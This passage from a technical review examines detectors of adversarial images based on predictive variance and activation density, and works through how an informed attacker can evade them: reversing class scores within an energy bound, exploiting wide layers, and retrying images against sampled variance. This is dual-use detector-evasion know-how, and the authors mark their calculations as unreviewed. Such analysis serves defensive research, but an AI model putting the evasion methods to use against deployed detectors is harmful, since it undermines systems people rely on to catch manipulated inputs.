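The response to noise was the weaker signal in small batches, but an informed attack degraded it much less. Zhou and colleagues explain that attackers struggle to make an image stable under noise while keeping the network's answer wrong. This is the most encouraging recent result for noise-based signals, but it depends on having many adversarial images at once. When 40 of the 50 images were clean, the combined test detected only 35 per cent of the batches, even with an ordinary attack. A predictive variance is computed for a single input, so it cannot combine evidence across a batch in this way.

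Density-based detectors of single images have done worse. *HALO* (2025) reports that an attack designed for a different type of score significantly reduced the AUROC of one variant of the Mahalanobis method. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) reversed the usual attack by changing images heavily while preserving the network's original, correct answer. The attacked network remained 100 per cent accurate and almost fully confident on CIFAR-10 photographs that had largely become coloured noise. A second network, not used in the attack, recognised only 48.5 per cent of them.

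A Mahalanobis detector on the hidden activations flagged all of Borji's images at a false alarm rate of about 5 per cent. An attacker who took the detector into account evaded it with no drop in the attack's success rate. The images that evaded it are plainly unfamiliar to a person, so the attacker produced feature collapse on purpose.

### What the energy bound guarantees

The following calculations are our own and have had no peer review. They start from the bound that needs no repair, V ≥ α𝔼[E_L], where E_L is the energy of the last hidden layer. If a detector flags every input whose variance exceeds v, any input that passes must have

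𝔼[E_L] ≤ v/α.

This prevents the opponent from using activations of very high energy, however they were found. But the region that remains also contains all the familiar inputs that pass, from every class, and the bound does not require the network's answer to be right there.

Suppose that the last layer's score for one class over another is w·h, and let s be the root mean square of this score on the training data, so that s² = wᵀΣw. An opponent wants to change the score from ks to ms. The change in h that adds the least energy is along Σw, and it changes the Gaussian energy by

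½(m² − k²).

Reversing a score from 2s to −2s therefore requires no increase in energy, and moving it from 2s to −s reduces the energy by 1.5. For the two correlated features with weights (1, 1), the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have scores of 2 and −2, but both have an energy of 0.53. If the output is a density uncertainty layer, both points also have the same variance. The bound does not limit how far a small change to the image can move the activations, which depends on the earlier layers.

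The energy limit also weakens as the layer gets wider. Within the region E ≤ e, the score can reach s√(2e). For 512 independent Gaussian activations, the threshold that 1 per cent of familiar inputs exceed is about 293, which allows a score 24 times its usual size. Such an input can have average energy, so the two-sided score that Park and Blei use would not catch it either.

These figures assume that variance is exactly proportional to energy. With ordinary dropout, the ratio of variance to energy can change between inputs, which gives the opponent more options. In the earlier layer of 50 ReLU units with equal weights, this ratio varied by a factor of 24, so an input could have up to 24 times the energy of a familiar one and the same variance.

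The bound on total energy would restrict all layers at once, but its corrected constant is usually too small to matter. The larger constant holds only if later layers do not cancel much of the earlier noise, and an attacker would look for inputs where they cancel more of it.

The guarantee also applies only to the scores, because the softmax function can turn a large variance in a score into almost none in the probabilities. Estimating the variance from a limited number of passes also lets an opponent try the same image repeatedly. An image that the detector flags in 90 per cent of attempts has a 65 per cent chance of getting through at least once in ten. Calculating the variance or the energy directly removes this weakness.

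Feinman and colleagues wanted to measure both density and variance because an image near the wrong class might have a normal density but a high variance. If variance is proportional to energy, it adds no information as a second signal.

Leblanc, Rasolomanana and Armenta (2024), in *Hidden Activations Are Not Enough*, propose replacing the activations with a matrix that keeps more information about the input. In a ReLU network without constants, each entry is an input value times the total weight of its active paths to an output. The small example network with input (1, 2) has the entries −2 and 7, which sum to its output of 5. Two inputs with the same hidden activations can still differ in these entries. Multiplying a hidden activation by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten changes neither the entries nor the network's output. It does change the distances in Feinman and colleagues'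 density estimate. Leblanc and colleagues tested the matrices on adversarial images of digits and clothing. An informed opponent could also search for inputs with ordinary matrices, although having more numbers to match may make the search harder.
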